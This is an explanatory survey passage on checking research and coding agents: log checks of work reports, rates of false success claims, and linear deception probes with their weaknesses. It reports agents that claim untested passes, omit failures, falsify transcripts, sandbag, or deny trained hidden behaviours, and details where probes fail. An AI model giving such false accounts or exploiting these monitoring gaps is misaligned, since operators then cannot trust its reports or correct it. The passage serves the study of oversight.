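A citation check shows only whether the cited source supports the claim. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) makes this point about research agents and has its checker look for outside evidence, including for claims without a citation. Huang and colleagues do the same, because a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or chosen selectively. Searching more widely reduces this problem, but several documents can repeat the same mistake, and the literature does not cover some questions.

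For much of an agent's work, there is also no wider literature to search. The only evidence for September's hours may be the payroll file and the timesheets behind it. The checker can compare the two, but it will approve a false total if the clerk's error is in both.

Judge models also make mistakes, which affect both the checks and the tests of those checks. Human experts are not a reliable standard either. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The experts got 60.8% of these right. About four in five of the hidden claims were unsupported, mostly because the researchers had planted an error, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%. The experts had evidently accepted many unsupported claims.

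Human reviewers did much better when they reviewed a model's verdict and evidence instead of starting from scratch. After three rounds of such review, their accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. A wrong verdict from the model led them to change a correct answer in only 2.8% of cases.

The benchmark's final answers come from this process, and DeepFact-Eval supplied the verdicts in two of the three rounds, so its score may be somewhat inflated. On two older sets of claims, SciFact and Factcheck-Bench, it agreed with the existing labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time. Huang and colleagues reviewed the disagreements, attributed many of them to faulty or ambiguous labels, and put its real accuracy at 94.7% and 93.0%. An operator can limit the harm from wrong verdicts by keeping the evidence behind each one, so that someone can dispute it later.

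### True claims that mislead

A report can pass every one of these checks and still lead its reader to the wrong decision. Suppose the finance manager asks an agent whether to renew the staffing agency's contract, and the agent writes:

- The agency charges £22 an hour.
- Its main rival charges £24 an hour.
- The agency supplied 48 of the 50 workers requested in September.

The new contract, the rival's quotation and the timesheets support all three claims. But the contract also adds a booking fee of £4 an hour, which brings the agency's cost to £26 an hour, while the rival's price includes all fees. At 1,240 hours a month, the manager expects to save £2,480 by renewing but pays £2,480 more.

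Semantic entropy would not help, since the agent would give the same £22 each time. A claim checker would find £22 in the contract and approve it. To catch the problem, a detector would have to work out that the manager is likely to conclude the agency is cheaper, and test that conclusion against the whole contract.

Research on detecting misleading omissions has mostly concerned news. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that misleading omissions in news previews rarely change the topic but distort what the story implies, and that adding the missing background often corrects them. In the agent's report, one sentence about the booking fee would be enough. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight kinds of omission, including missing background, missing comparisons and missing consequences.

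However, genuine news omits things too, and in that study it simplified complex issues more often than false news did. Any summary leaves out most of its source, so a detector that flagged every omission would flag every summary. A useful detector would need to flag only omissions that could change the reader's decision, so it would need to know what that decision is. Here, the decision is clear from the manager's request, but someone who later finds the report in a shared folder may use it to make a different one.

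## False accounts of the agent's own work: log checks and deception probes

An agent's statements about its own work should be easier to check than its statements about the world, because the operator can record what the agent did. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in the program that exports payroll data. The agent edits the program, then either reports that all the tests pass without having run them, or runs them and leaves three failures out of its report. In both cases, the developer may release a faulty program.

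A report can be false even when the agent did real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The developer found out only when the same errors came back.

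### Error, carelessness and deception

A false report may be an honest error. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tests agents on repairing computer systems. It included a database fault that an outside process restored about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 runs. Each time, it had written a test entry before the fault returned, so it had some evidence for its claim.

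A careless agent claims more than it has checked. One agent in Yang and colleagues' sample kept only one line of a code checker's output, which listed 236 files checked and none fixed. The agent then reported "All clean," but the line showed only that the check had finished, and a later check found a formatting error.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. This excludes mistakes, as well as statements the model knows are false but makes without trying to mislead anyone.

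A log can help identify errors because it shows what the agent observed before writing its report. If the last test run failed but the agent reported a pass, the correct result was in its context. The agent may have overlooked that result, so the log alone doesn't establish deception. The agent's chain of thought is better evidence if it contains a plan to hide the failure, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

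Experimenters can also change the circumstances and run the task again. Smith and colleagues compare this to testing a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, it is probably whining out of learned habit, not to change what the owner believes. Experimenters could tell the coding agent in half the runs that someone will repeat the tests. If it hides failures mainly when it expects no check, deception becomes a more likely explanation. Carelessness might also decline when the agent expects a check, so the experimenters should count only runs in which the agent had seen the failed tests.

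### How a log check works

In a log check, the software splits the agent's report into claims, works out what record would support each claim, and looks for that record in the log. The table applies these steps to a report on the payroll export.

| Claim | Record that would support it | Record in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I changed the rounding rule." | An edit to the rule | An edit to the rule | Supported |
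| "I ran all 212 tests after the change and they passed." | A run of 212 tests after the edit, with no failures | One run of 40 tests, before the edit | Contradicted |
| "The new version is running on the finance server." | A reply from the server with the new version number | A request to install it, with the reply "queued" | Undecided |

The second result depends on a complete log. If the agent could have run tests through a channel the log doesn't cover, the missing entry is only weak evidence that it didn't run them.

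Someone has to query the server to check the third claim, because the installation may have finished after the last log entry. Even if it did, the agent had no grounds for saying so. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks that arise without an attack, counts an agent's report of success as false when the tool returned an unknown outcome.

The software also has to match each claim to records of the right version and the right object. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent released a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had succeeded on the previous version. Even careful matching leaves some claims undecided. Of 395 disputed claims that agents later admitted were wrong or unsupported, Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 (14%) because the records did not establish the state of the work.

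Checking only the claims in a report cannot reveal what the report omits. The software therefore also needs to list the steps that failed and were never fixed, and look for each one in the report. In one task in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents, an agent tried to revoke a credential and the tool aborted the operation. The agent disclosed this in its report, so the failed step did not make the report deceptive.

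### Why the agent must not control the log

Records that agents write themselves are weak evidence of what they did. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined four agent designs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks with apps for email, payments and shopping. Agents of two designs recorded every task they finished as a success, whatever the outcome. Agents may also falsify records. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents made their transcripts show one command while another ran.

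The tool gateway should therefore record each call and its full result before passing the result to the agent, and store both where the agent has no permission to change them. The agent can still write a command that filters a tool's output. The gateway then records only the filtered output, so the check has to read the command as well.

An accurate log can also support a false claim. In the *Incident-Arena* test, the log would have contained a successful write to the database. Separate checks of the database's final state exposed all 11 false reports. For the payroll export, the operator could have another program run the 212 tests after the agent finishes.

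### How often agents report falsely

Several studies from 2026 measured false reports, though they measured different things. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. Advani examined both AppWorld and tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company.

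| Study | Sample | Judge | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports from real coding sessions | Two researchers | 37.2% of reports had at least one false or unsupported claim |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes of developer objection or correction | GPT-5.4, with human checks on samples | 22.6% of episodes |
| Advani, tau2-bench | 1,730 failed tasks | Database state and text patterns, with human checks on a sample | 35.6% of failures |
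| Advani, AppWorld | 1,879 failed tasks with a recorded status | Programmed tests and the agent's recorded status | 75.8% of failures |

The 37.2% includes minor errors, such as a wrong count that left the rest of a directory comparison usable. Tang and colleagues' figure covers only problems that developers noticed and mentioned. The tau2-bench figure is much lower, 6.2%, as a share of all 9,876 runs, because most runs succeeded. The AppWorld figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence about current agents. None of these studies assessed how many of the false reports were deceptive.

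In tau2-bench, agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed shop tasks, but only 3% of failed phone-company tasks. In the phone-company tasks, the simulated customer could independently check whether the problem was fixed. Advani suggests that such checks may reduce false reports, but one group of tasks is not enough to show that the checks caused the difference.

In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, resolving a false report took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of agent activity, although half took less than six minutes.

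### How accurate the automatic check is

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a log checker, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It checks each claim in an agent's report against the record of the agent's work, using a list of common kinds of misreporting. They compared it with the same model only asked to find unfaithful claims in the report, in a test of 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
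|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 59.7% | 4.2% | 78.8% |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 2.2% | 90.9% |

These figures imply that about a fifth of the claims were false or unsupported. If only 2% were, FaithDetector's precision would fall to about 44% at the same recall and false positive rate. Reports in this test averaged about six claims. If errors were independent, 13% of wholly accurate reports of that length would get at least one false flag. One false flag was on a claim about a file that an installation normally creates. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed, but the researchers accepted it.

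The study may overstate the detector's accuracy, because the human labels and the detector's results could contain some of the same errors. It also covered only public software projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs.

Language models did much worse as judges in Advani's tests. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether agents had completed tasks in tau2-bench, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept the agents' confident closing statements as evidence of success. A simple classifier that weighed words and pairs of words reached 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data.

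The two studies are compatible because FaithDetector uses a newer model and checks individual claims, whereas Advani's judges gave a verdict on the whole task. GPT-6 Astra missed 40% of the false claims when asked a general question, so a strong model without a careful procedure is not enough.

### The deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues

Some researchers hope to detect deception from the model's activations, which might help when the log doesn't show whether a claim is true. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) presents an influential probe for this. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) explains how it works.

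The training examples come in pairs. The developers instruct the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one version and a deceptive person in the other, then supply the same reply in both, such as "The blue whale is the…". They leave out the last five tokens so the probe cannot learn from whether the finished sentence is true.

For each remaining token, they record the activations h at one layer and fit the weights w and constant b of a simple probe by logistic regression:

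probability of the deceptive version = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

To score a new reply, the software averages the scores of its tokens.

The developers tested the probe on replies that the model wrote itself. In one scenario, the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety test, known as sandbagging. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.96 on datasets like these.

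The original study also reported high recall at a 1% false positive rate, but part of this result did not replicate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the published code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the method scores whole replies. When they set it using scores for whole replies, recall on the role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. With that recall and a 1% false positive rate, if 10 of 1,000 statements were lies, the probe would flag about seven lies and ten honest statements.

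### Where detection gets worse

The probe does much worse on a wider range of lies. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes both lies prompted by instructions and lies learned in training. According to Cooney and colleagues, Kretschmar's team found that this kind of probe performed near chance in many settings.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same design on ten data sets with a small Gemma model. The average AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the model was instructed to lie, but 0.374 on questions that the model could answer correctly but was under pressure to answer falsely. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. When they chose the best probe for each data set from probes trained with different instructions, the average rose to 0.797. They chose after seeing the results, so an operator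 might not gain as much.

Lies that a model learned in training are particularly hard to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One treated its user as female and used feminine grammar in French translations, but said it did not know the user's gender. The next table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught (recall) and the share of honest replies that pass, so chance is 0.5.

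| Detector | Lies prompted by instructions | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The first probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest replies, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary replies no longer separated the two. The probe also did badly when instructions, rather than training, produced the same lies about gender, so training was not the only cause. The second probe did well on the instructed lies, which suggests that training weakened the signal it relies on.

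A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained models. But this detector had an advantage, because the researchers had discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

Wrong labels may explain some poor results. In one part of Liars' Bench, an automated check by Cooney and colleagues disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies. A model that states a falsehood it has come to believe is not lying, so a good lie detector should not flag it.

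*AgentDecept* (2026), the most relevant test for false work reports, examined tool-using agents under pressure. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification when set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when set to flag 1%. Even at 1%, a harmless run of 50 turns would have about a 40% chance of at least one false flag if errors were independent.

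### Intention or instruction

Researchers disagree about whether such a probe detects an intention to deceive or something that merely accompanies deception in its training examples. Natarajan and colleagues favour the first view. In 2,000 variations of the probe, the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The probe therefore seems to learn little about the facts. But the paired examples differ only in their instructions, so the same result would be expected if the probe detected an instruction to be dishonest.

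Success on other kinds of lies is better evidence for their view. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes only on falsehoods about the context, but the probes also detected falsehoods that models told about themselves. On five of eight models with a hidden goal, they detected denials of the goal with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.997. On a model that sandbagged in mathematics, their AUROC was only 0.63.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested the other explanation. They had models answer factual questions as characters such as a flat-earther. At first, the false answers followed instructions to play the character and the true answers followed ordinary instructions, so a probe could do well by recognising the instructions. They then placed both answers after the same character instructions.

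A further test separated telling the truth from following instructions. A model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, while the false one, "[11]", followed it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
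| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play training | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The test with shared instructions does not settle the dispute, because a model that plays a flat-earther may not intend to deceive anyone. The arithmetic test is harder to reconcile with the idea that the earlier probes detect only intention, because such probes should not score a correct sum as more deceptive than a wrong one. Whether a model obeys its instructions clearly affects these probes' scores.

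The new probe does better because its training included cases where the model had to obey an instruction to answer wrongly. It may still rely on other, untested clues. On another model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for misleading clues, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instructions.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that its probes detected deceptive instructions even when the model's answer was correct. The paper suggests using the probes to monitor intent, but they could not show whether the model had deceived anyone. The *AgentDecept* result has a similar limit. Its probe used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed records of Gemini's work, so it could not have detected Gemini's intention directly and must have relied on signs of falsification in the text.

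Causal experiments could help, since researchers can change activations along the direction a probe reads and see whether the model becomes more or less deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) did this and found that success at detecting deception does not always come with success at controlling it. A probe may therefore detect deception without reading the mechanism that produces it.

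On present evidence, a flag from such a probe does not justify accusing an agent of lying. An operator could still use the scores to decide which undecided claims to check first. In the payroll example, a false flag would lead to one unnecessary query to the finance server.
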